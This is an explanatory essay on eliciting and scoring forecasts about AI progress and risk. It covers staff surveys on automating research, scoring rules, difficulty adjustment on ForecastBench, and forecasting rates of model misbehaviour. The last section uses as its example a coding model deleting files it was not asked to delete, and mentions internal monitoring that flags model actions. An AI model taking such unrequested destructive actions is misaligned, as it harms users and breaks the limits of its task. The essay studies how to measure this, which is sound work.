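Self-reports and trials can also differ because they measure different quantities. Suppose AI lets an engineer finish her usual 40 hours of main work in 32, and she uses the other 8 to build small tools that would have taken her 40 hours by hand. She can honestly report that she did 80 hours' worth of work in 40, a gain of 100%. But if she would never have built those tools without AI, because an hour of such work is worth only a fifth as much as an hour of her main work, the value of what she produced rose by only 20%. A survey question has to specify which quantity respondents should estimate, as a forecasting question does.

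Neither figure measures the pace of AI progress. Anthropic wrote in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview that doubling each person's productivity would speed up progress by much less than a factor of two, because extra research effort has diminishing returns.

### From the survey to expected progress

Anthropic had surveyed staff before Opus 4.6, and its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 has a section on one such survey. For Mythos Preview, it surveyed eighteen people. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four thought it had a 50% chance of being able to after three months of work on scaffolding. Anthropic did not follow up this time and published the answers unchanged, adding that it suspected the numbers would fall after "a clarifying dialogue".

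Five of eighteen is 28%, slightly below the 31% of first answers for Opus 4.6, even though Mythos Preview was clearly the stronger model. Staff may have come to expect more of a junior researcher, or the samples may have been too small to show a difference. Either way, the survey was a poor way to track progress from one model to the next. Anthropic relied mainly instead on the judgement of the official responsible for its safety policy, who drew on conversations with employees and on the model's performance in daily work.

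The threshold for automated research had changed as well. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) went through five versions between February and July. By April, a model would cross the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI dramatically sped up progress, for example by producing two years of progress in one. The survey question was still about a single junior researcher. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, from May, has headings for examples of the model's shortcomings and for the trend in its capabilities, but none for a staff survey.

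A measured trend avoids some of the survey's problems, but it is available only late and can be interpreted in different ways. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the threshold by mid-July. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version's figures, but that most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed.

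METR also spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data for a broader study and concluded that models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Its evidence included staff surveys, about fifteen interviews, and data on performance and computing power. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included.

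On November 9, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold. The next day, it stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The two statements are compatible because a forecast alone can trigger the policy, which applies when Anthropic will "observe or expect" a doubling of the pace.

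A good argument for such a rule is that safeguards based on test scores come too late, because the research behind the scores is already months old by the time they show that progress has doubled. If late safeguards are much worse than early ones, the company should act well before it is sure of the doubling.

However, it is hard to hold anyone to the determination as a forecast. Zinner notes that Anthropic named no models, dates or amount of acceleration in the filing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and according to Zinner this included forecasts for future models. Even a dated forecast might be impossible to resolve, because the outcome would depend on how fast progress would have been without AI, and a team with access to internal data could only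 place the current acceleration between 1.1 and 2.9.

The announcement can also affect whether the forecast comes true. Once Anthropic meets the threshold, it plans to record critical development work and do more security research and testing. If these precautions slow its progress, the expected doubling may never happen, and observers might wrongly conclude that the forecast was mistaken.

### When the forecast decides what happens

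A similar problem arises whenever a company acts on a forecast and then scores it. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of causing a serious incident without extra safeguards and a 5% chance with them, and the company adds the safeguards if the forecast is above 20%. If a forecaster reports 30%, the company adds the safeguards and the chance falls to 5%. If she reports 5%, the company doesn't add them and the chance stays at 30%, so both forecasts are wrong. Under the one-dollar quadratic rule, she does best by reporting just over 20%, which earns her an average of 93 cents, although she doesn't believe the risk is 20% with or without the safeguards. The company should ask for two forecasts, one with the safeguards and one without, but it will then observe the outcome for only one of them.

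If the company withholds the model altogether, it never observes how the model behaves in public use, so nobody can score forecasts of that behaviour. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic announced in August that it did not plan to release an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than its best public one.

An unscored forecast creates an incentive to lie. Suppose a company releases a model only if its forecaster puts the risk of a serious incident at 10% or less, and pays her up to $100 by the quadratic rule once the outcome is known. She believes the risk is 20%. If she reports 20%, the company withholds the model and she earns nothing. If she reports 10%, the company releases it and she expects

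$100 × [1 − 0.2 × 0.8 − (0.1 − 0.2)²] = $83.

The company can remove this incentive by paying her a fixed $91 whenever it withholds the model, which is what an honest forecaster who puts the risk at the 10% threshold expects to earn from a release. If she believes the risk is lower, she expects more than $91 from an honest report. If she believes it is higher, she expects less than $91 from any report that leads to a release. But she then has no incentive to distinguish a risk of 20% from one of 80%, since she earns $91 either way.

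### Randomised decisions

A fixed payment is not enough when the company chooses between two uncertain options and wants probabilities for both. Suppose it will deploy whichever of two models the forecaster rates more likely to work. She believes model A has a 60% chance of working and model B a 20% chance. If she reports this, the company deploys A, and she expects $76 under a $100 quadratic rule. If she instead reports 10% for A, the company deploys B, which will probably fail, and she expects $84, because B's failure is easier to predict than A's success. The company can't detect the lie because it never runs A.

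The computer scientists Yiling Chen, Ian Kash, Mike Ruberry and Victor Shnayder worked out a remedy in 2011. The company chooses at random, giving every option some chance, and divides the forecaster's score by the chance of the option it actually chose. If it deploys option i with probability qᵢ, her expected payment is

Σ qᵢ × (expected score for i)/qᵢ = Σ (expected score for i).

The deployment probabilities cancel, so she can't gain by changing them. She is in effect paid for both forecasts, and honest reporting maximizes her expected payment for each. Suppose the company has a 90% chance of deploying the model she rates higher and a 10% chance of deploying the other. If she reports honestly, she expects $76 + $84 = $160. If she reports 10% for A, she now expects $51 + $84 = $135, which is $25 less.

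The correction has drawbacks. Because the company rarely scores forecasts about the less favoured model, each one pays up to $1,000, ten times the original maximum. If the company scored them only 1% of the time, the maximum would be $10,000. Paying in lottery tickets would deal with risk aversion, but a chance of winning can't exceed 100%, so the company would have to scale down every score, which would weaken the incentives.

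The method also doesn't correct for a forecaster's other interests. If she gets a $1,000 bonus when B is deployed, her lie earns her an extra $800 on average, because it raises B's chance of deployment from 10% to 90%. That is far more than the $25 the lie costs her. A company that only wants the better model can get it more cheaply by paying her $100 if the model it deploys works. She will then recommend A, but she has no reason to reveal how likely either model is to work.

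### Forecasts of tests that will happen anyway

Randomising is reasonable when both options are harmless, such as two web page layouts, but rarely acceptable when deciding whether to release a model that may be dangerous. The company would have to release some models that its own forecasters had warned against, and the people harmed would mostly be outsiders who had not agreed to the experiment. Some harms, such as the theft of a model or help with a weapon, can't be undone. The company's promise to follow the random draw would also be hard to believe. Forecasters who expect managers to overrule a draw in favour of releasing a risky model would again expect no pay for that forecast.

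A better approach is to pay for forecasts of outcomes that will be observed whatever the forecaster reports. Before each release decision, a company can commit to running a fixed set of tests, such as an outside evaluation or the week-long research assignments described above. It collects the forecasts, runs all the tests and pays every forecaster, even if it then withholds the model. Forecasters must not be able to influence the results, so the people who run the tests or adjust the model to pass them can't take part.

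Anthropic could also score forecasts against outcomes from internal use, without releasing a model. Its risk report describes models being deployed inside the company before their public release. Employees could forecast how often the company's monitoring system will flag a model's actions during a fixed trial period. If two versions are both safe enough for internal use, the company could also assign them to teams at random and apply Chen and colleagues' method.

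Test results still leave open how a model will behave in public use. Suppose a forecaster thinks a model has an 80% chance of passing the tests, and that the risk of a serious incident in public use is 1% if it passes and 15% if it fails. Her overall estimate of the risk is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 15% = 3.8%. The company can always pay her for the 80% forecast, but it can score the 1% forecast only if it releases models that pass. If it withholds every model that fails, it will never learn whether the 15% forecast was right.

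## Comparing forecasts from different studies

A company that scores forecasts before every release can check whether its engineers predict better than outsiders, or better than they did a year ago. Researchers make similar comparisons between published studies. In either case, a difference in scores may be due to the forecasters, to easier questions, or to a payment rule that changed what people reported.

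The table sets out the main cases from the preceding sections.

| | Dreyfuss and Raux | He and colleagues | Longitudinal Expert AI Panel | Agarwal and colleagues | Anthropic's staff survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target quantity | Chance that one recorded answer is right | Average choice over many runs | Future events, quantities and panel votes | Chance that a statement is true | Whether a model has a better than even chance of replacing a junior researcher within three months |
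| Model | ChatGPT on GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o, not named to participants | Whatever AI exists by the date in question | GPT-4o without internet access | Claude Opus 4.6 with better tools |
| Forecasters | 911 people | 300 Americans | 339 experts, 60 superforecasters, 1,400 members of the public | 1,501 Americans | 16 technical staff |
| Payment rule | Binarized rule | Bonus for landing within 10% | Fixed fee, plus prizes for accuracy | Fixed sum per correct verdict, plus a lottery for accurate probabilities | None described |
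| Size of incentive | 10 to 30 cents per forecast | 10 cents per prediction | Fee of $8 to $167 per survey | 35 cents per verdict, $20 lottery prize | None described |
| Resolution | ChatGPT's recorded answer | GPT-4o's measured average | Published data or a later vote | Answer key | None |
| Assumption most at risk | A tenth of a cent makes people careful | The best-paid answer is the average | Pay rises in proportion to the score | Reviewers choose the exact number with care | Somebody will establish the outcome |

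None of these five studies gave forecasters much reason to get the exact number right. When Dreyfuss and Raux, and Agarwal and colleagues, paid for probabilities, misreporting a probability by ten points cost a forecaster less than a cent on average. The studies therefore rely largely on people's willingness to answer sincerely.

The studies' headline numbers can't be compared because they measure different things. In the ChatGPT study, the average forecast was an 80% chance that a 2023 chatbot got one school mathematics problem right. On the panel's question about rapid progress, the average forecast was 23%, measured as a share of future votes. The Anthropic result is a count of people on one side of 50%, and none of the sixteen staff still called replacement likely after the follow-up. These numbers don't show that the public is more optimistic about AI than experts are.

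Forecasts are much safer to compare within a study than across studies, because everyone in a study faced the same rule and usually the same questions. A researcher can still compare the accuracy of groups from different studies if both groups gave probabilities and both sets of questions have resolved, but their average Brier scores alone are not enough.

### What a Brier score is made of

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split an average Brier score into three parts. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, give a general version. For yes-or-no events, the researcher first groups the forecasts by the probability stated. Let f be the probability stated in a group, o the share of its events that happened, w the group's share of all forecasts, and ō the share of all events that happened. Then

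Brier score = ō(1 − ō) + Σ w(f − o)² − Σ w(o − ō)².

The term ō(1 − ō) is the Brier score of a forecaster who always states the base rate, the overall share of events that happened. The next term measures miscalibration. The last term measures discrimination (often called "resolution"), which is how well the forecaster separated events that happened from events that didn't. Discrimination is subtracted because lower Brier scores are better.

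Suppose a forecaster gives a model a 90% chance of solving each of 60 tasks, of which it solves 48, and a 30% chance of solving each of 40 others, of which it solves 12. The base rate is 60%, so the base-rate term is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Her 90% forecasts came true 80% of the time, which adds 0.6 × 0.1² = 0.006 for miscalibration. Her discrimination is 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.06, which is subtracted. Her Brier score is therefore 0.24 + 0.006 − 0.06 = 0.186.

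The base-rate term can easily outweigh the others. ChatGPT solved 82% of Dreyfuss and Raux's problems, so someone who forecast 82% every time would have scored 0.148. People solved 67% on average, so someone who forecast 67% every time for a random person would have scored 0.221. The forecasts about ChatGPT look far more accurate, even though neither forecaster knows which problems are hard. For GPT-4, which solved about 95% of the problems, the same method would have scored 0.048. Brier scores for forecasts about AI can therefore improve every year just because models solve more of the tasks.

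Calibration alone is no better as a measure. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each of them a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the others. Her calibration is worse, because one in five of her 10% forecasts came true, but her forecasts are clearly more useful. Her Brier score is also better, at 0.0085 compared with 0.0099 for the first forecaster (lower is better).

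The split is also unreliable in small samples. If a forecaster correctly gives each of ten events a 70% chance, the share that happens will still typically differ from 70% by about 14 percentage points, and the formula will give an average miscalibration of 0.21/10 = 0.021, more than three times the figure in the example above. The same noise inflates discrimination. The results also depend on how the researcher rounds forecasts into groups. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) proposes an algorithm that forms the groups from the data, so that the share of events that happen never falls as the stated probability rises.

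### Skill scores and the choice of baseline

A skill score measures the improvement over some reference forecast as a share of the improvement that a perfect forecast would achieve. *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* traces the definition to Murphy and Daan. Since a perfect Brier score is zero,

skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score)/(reference Brier score).

With the base rate as the reference, the forecaster above has a skill of 1 − 0.186/0.24, or 22.5%. Someone who always states the base rate has a skill of zero, whether the model solves half the tasks or nearly all.

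This baseline depends on how the questions are worded, which is a weakness when the questions are about AI. Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 tasks and a forecaster gives it a 90% chance on each. Her Brier score is 0.09, the same as the reference, so her skill is zero. Suppose half of the questions are then reworded to ask whether the model will fail, and five of the ten failures are in that half. She answers 10% to each reworded question, and her Brier score is still 0.09. But half of all the answers are now "yes", so the reference score rises to 0.25 and her skill rises to 64%. Merkle and Hartman point out that a base rate means little when "yes" has no common meaning across questions. A researcher should either word all the questions in the same direction or use a separate baseline for each type of question.

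When forecasters can see useful information on the screen, the natural baseline is the score they would get by copying it. Agarwal and colleagues' reviewers did 0.2 percentage points better than the AI, which is less than 1% of the possible improvement over that baseline.

Skill scores are useful for describing results, but paying forecasters by them can distort incentives because the scores are divided by a number that depends on the outcomes. Normalised scores could cause a similar problem on the expert panel. Paying by the Brier score and calculating skill afterwards is safer.

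### A worse score from the better forecasters

Suppose engineers and members of the public each choose 100 tasks and forecast a model's success on them. The engineers choose mostly hard tasks and the public mostly easy ones. The model solves half of the hard tasks and 90% of the easy ones.

| | Engineers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Hard tasks | 80 tasks, Brier score 0.18 | 20 tasks, Brier score 0.24 |
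| Easy tasks | 20 tasks, Brier score 0.05 | 80 tasks, Brier score 0.08 |
| All tasks | 0.154 | 0.112 |

The engineers did better than the public on both hard and easy tasks, but their overall score is worse. Anyone who saw only the overall scores in the last row would wrongly choose the public for future forecasts.

A skill score with a separate baseline for each kind of task corrects this. A forecaster who said 50% for every hard task and 90% for every easy one would have scored 0.218 on the engineers' tasks and 0.122 on the public's. Measured against that baseline, the engineers' skill is 29% and the public's is 8%. If the baseline were instead the overall base rate for each group's tasks, the public's skill would appear to be 24%, mostly because they could tell which tasks were easy.

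The problem also occurs in real studies. *An IRT forecasting model* warns that a person's average Brier score depends on which events they choose to forecast. In *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026), a study of language models as forecasters, differences between questions accounted for 85.2% of the variation in Brier scores, and differences between models accounted for 0.5%. The study included only seven models, so the 0.5% figure is rough. But if human forecasters are similar, the difference between two average scores on different sets of questions is mostly due to the questions.

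### Difficulty adjustment on ForecastBench

ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of forecasting ability, has to compare people and AI systems that answered different questions about world events. Its remedy is to adjust each score for the difficulty of the question. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the formula:

adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty.

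In the engineers' example, suppose the difficulty of each kind of task is the midpoint of the two groups' scores (0.21 for hard tasks and 0.065 for easy ones). The adjusted scores are then about 0.11 for the engineers and 0.16 for the public, which restores the right order.

ForecastBench estimates difficulty in two ways, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?* For questions taken from prediction markets, it uses the market's own Brier score. For questions generated from data series, it fits a statistical model in which

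Brier score = forecaster's effect + question's effect + noise,

and treats the question's effect as its difficulty.

That model needs a link between the sets of questions. If two studies have no questions and no forecasters in common, one can add 0.05 to the effect of every forecaster in one study, subtract 0.05 from the effect of every question in it, and fit the data equally well, so one can't tell worse forecasters from harder questions. ForecastBench has links, but some are indirect. Bastani and colleagues note that GPT-4.5 answered none of the questions that superforecasters answered in July 2024, so the two can be compared only through other AI models.

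The forecasters used to link studies must also stay equally good over time. A language model that learned nothing after 2024 will forecast the events of 2026 less well, and its decline could make the statistical model overestimate how hard the later questions are. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis of ForecastBench, explains that the benchmark therefore leaves models out of its difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past the end of their training data. A similar problem could affect market questions, because if markets become more accurate, the same forecast will look worse against them.

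The formula also assumes that a hard question adds the same amount to everyone's score. Dominus checked this on 423,396 forecasts and found that it doesn't hold. When the market's Brier score on a question was 0.10 higher, the average forecaster's was only about 0.067 higher, so people and models with many hard questions got adjusted scores that were too good. But correcting for this changed the superforecasters' result by only 0.0006.

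These assumptions matter to a current dispute. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts came from a single round in 2024, with forecasters working largely alone. The institute had warned that the extrapolation becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new human round for the autumn. Good Judgment sells forecasts, but its objection is sound, because adjusting for difficulty can't show how well the superforecasters would do today or in teams.

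The same forecasts can get a different published score later. ForecastBench now reports the Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as 100 × (1 − √Brier score). The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts had not changed. Dominus attributes the fall to a 37% rise in the average difficulty that the formula adds back. Index values from different dates are therefore not comparable. The index is also not a safe basis for payment, because for a single question it is the linear rule, which rewards answers of 0% or 100%. Kučinskas and colleagues first called it strictly proper, but corrected themselves after readers pointed this out.

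A simpler adjustment subtracts the crowd's score on the same question from each forecaster's score. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) uses the median of the previous eleven forecasters as the crowd. The adjustment works well for comparing people in one tournament but badly for comparing two studies, because subtracting each study's crowd score also removes any difference between the crowds.

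Two teams studying forecasts of AI could make their studies easier to compare with little extra work. They could agree on twenty tasks, record one model's results on them, keep the results private, and include the same twenty questions about those results in both studies.

### Control questions with known probabilities

A difficulty adjustment corrects for differences in question difficulty, but not for misreporting. To measure misreporting, a researcher can include a few events whose probabilities she announces, as Danz and colleagues did with their urns. If she uses the same screen and payment as for the AI questions, the gap between the reported and announced probabilities estimates the study's elicitation error.

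Researchers can't simply apply the Pittsburgh estimate of false reporting to another study, because the rate varies greatly between studies. Healy and John Kagel paid 307 students in Ohio for their forecasts. For an event with a 60% chance, 8% of those told only that accuracy paid gave a wrong answer, compared with 3% of those who saw the details of the binarized rule. For an event with a 50% chance, the rates were 6% and 15%. In Pittsburgh, the rates of false reports were 22% without the details and 42% with them. Healy concludes that the Pittsburgh result doesn't replicate and suggests possible reasons, such as the use of a clickable slider there instead of a typed number, but nobody has established which of the differences matters.

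Suppose the control questions show that the average report for an event with probability p is 0.145 + 0.71p, which is the pull towards 50% that Danz and colleagues estimated for fully informed participants. The researcher can reverse it:

estimated belief = (average report − 0.145)/0.71.

If this distortion had applied to both of Dreyfuss and Raux's groups, the effect of difficulty on forecasts would be −0.45 for ChatGPT instead of −0.32, and −0.92 for people instead of −0.65. The ratio between the two effects stays the same, so some comparisons are still valid without a correction.

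The correction applies only to averages. If seven in ten people report honestly and the rest write 50%, the average is the same as if everyone had moved their forecast 30% of the way toward 50%. Correcting each person's forecast would then distort the honest ones, so that they no longer matched what those people believed.

Whether the correction carries over to forecasts about AI depends on the source of the error. A slider that is hard to set precisely affects every question alike, but many errors appear only when people are unsure. Healy and Kagel had students answer in pairs and read their chats. Under the binarized rule, pairs began to experiment with the payment calculator mostly on questions where they had little idea of the answer. One pair had to judge how likely someone was to know the capital of Australia, and raised their answer from 90% to 100% because the calculator showed a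 higher chance of winning. This error would never have shown up on questions about marbles, and forecasts about AI are much more like the question about Australia.

Harder control questions only partly help, because when people have to work out a probability from several clues, a wrong answer may be an honest report of a mistake in reasoning. Very easy control questions are also a problem, because people find a question about a fair coin suspicious, as Healy notes.

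A better control for this purpose is a known probability about an AI. The researcher could write: "This model solved this task in 63 of 90 recorded runs. We will pick one of the 90 at random. What is the chance that it is a success?" The answer is 70%. If participants answer correctly about marbles but say 80% for the model, their feelings about AI are affecting their reports. Such questions would still not detect distortions from hedging or office politics, because participants have no outside stake in the recorded runs. For Anthropic's staff, those distortions would have been the more important source of error.

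### What a study should report

Published advice covers some of the items on this list. Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting at least the Brier score, calibration and the logarithmic score. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* recommends reporting separate results for different questions instead of one total. In its review of Anthropic's survey, METR asked for neutral wording and a description of each respondent's experience with the model. The other items come from problems in the five cases.

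1. The exact wording of each question, with all answer options and definitions. The expert panel's question about rapid progress shows why a paraphrase is not enough.
2. The model's version, settings and tools, the full prompt, and the number of runs behind each outcome. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini made almost opposite choices in He and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma.
3. How the outcome was established, and how often that method is wrong.
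4. What participants knew, including the model's name, any examples of its work, any AI estimate on the screen, and what they read about the payment.
5. The expected cost of a ten-point misreport. Under a quadratic or binarized rule, this is 1% of the difference between the best and worst payment, multiplied by the chance that the forecast counts. Hourly pay and any outside stakes belong here too.
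6. The number of people excluded from each group, the reasons, and the results with everyone included. If the researchers questioned anyone about their answers, they should give the answers before and after.
7. Every individual forecast, with its date and outcome. Other researchers can then calculate any score they like.

Item 5 has no single answer for some payment rules. The Social Science Prediction Platform's *About the Forecasting Panel* offers researchers $200 for each six months of forecasts about social science studies, and another $300 after a year to those in the more accurate half. A panelist near the middle of the ranking could lose $300 by misreporting once, but one far from the middle would lose nothing. A study with such a rule should report that the loss depends on the panelist's rank, rather than list $300 as the size of its incentive.

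### Forecasting how often a model misbehaves

Squared errors give very little weight to rare events. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 questions on events that have a 50% chance and 50 on events that have a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly, but says 50% for all the others, scores 0.125. One who says 5% for every rare event, but lowers her score on the others from 0.25 to 0.15, does better, at about 0.10. Someone worried about rare misbehaviour may prefer the first forecaster.

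The incentives to report truthfully are just as weak. Suppose a researcher asks whether a coding model in a single run will delete files nobody asked it to delete, and offers a $20 prize under the binarized rule. A forecaster who puts the chance at 0.5% loses only a twentieth of a cent on average by reporting zero.

It is better to ask about the measured rate. The researcher fixes the model version and writes 200 tasks, runs the model 50 times on each, and counts the runs with an unrequested deletion. Before seeing any results, each participant reads the definition, the tasks and a few sample runs of other tasks. She then states the probability that the count out of 10,000 will be:

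- at least 1;
- at least 10;
- at least 100;
- at least 1,000.

The computer draws one of the four answers and uses the binarized rule to determine whether the participant wins $20. Participants are told that accurate answers give them the best chance of winning, and they can ask for the details.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance of 1 to 9 deletions, a 30% chance of 10 to 99, and a 10% chance of 100 to 999. She should answer 100%, 40%, 10% and 0%. If she rounds the 10% down to zero, she loses an average of 20 cents when that answer is drawn, or 5 cents after accounting for the chance that it isn't. That is about a hundred times the penalty for rounding down in the single-run question, because the events being forecast are no longer rare, even though the misbehaviour is.

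Her answers also show whether she is sure of a low rate or thinks the rate is probably zero but might be high, even though both views could give the same probability for a single run. But her expected count could still be anywhere from about 14 to 135, mostly because the top band is wide. A researcher who needs a more precise expected count could add thresholds in that band, such as 300.

Resolution needs more care than usual. Paleka and colleagues mention error rates of 1% to 5% for one automated way of resolving questions. If the model deletes files in 10 of the 10,000 runs and an automated checker wrongly flags 1% of the others, the checker will report about 110 deletions, of which about 100 are false alarms. Someone has to read every flagged run, and a random sample of the rest in case the checker misses deletions.

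Two of the control questions should have announced chances of 10% and 40%, in the range where most answers will fall. The researcher also needs many counts to find out which group of forecasters is better, since a single count settles all four questions at once. Testing six models for five kinds of misbehaviour would give thirty counts, though forecasts for related models will tend to be wrong in the same direction.

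If 10,000 runs produce no deletions, the true rate on these tasks could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, because a rate that high produces no deletions in 10,000 independent runs about 5% of the time. Repeated runs of the same task are not fully independent, so the uncertainty is larger. At a rate of 3 in 10,000, a company whose model performs a million similar tasks a day could have 300 deletions a day.
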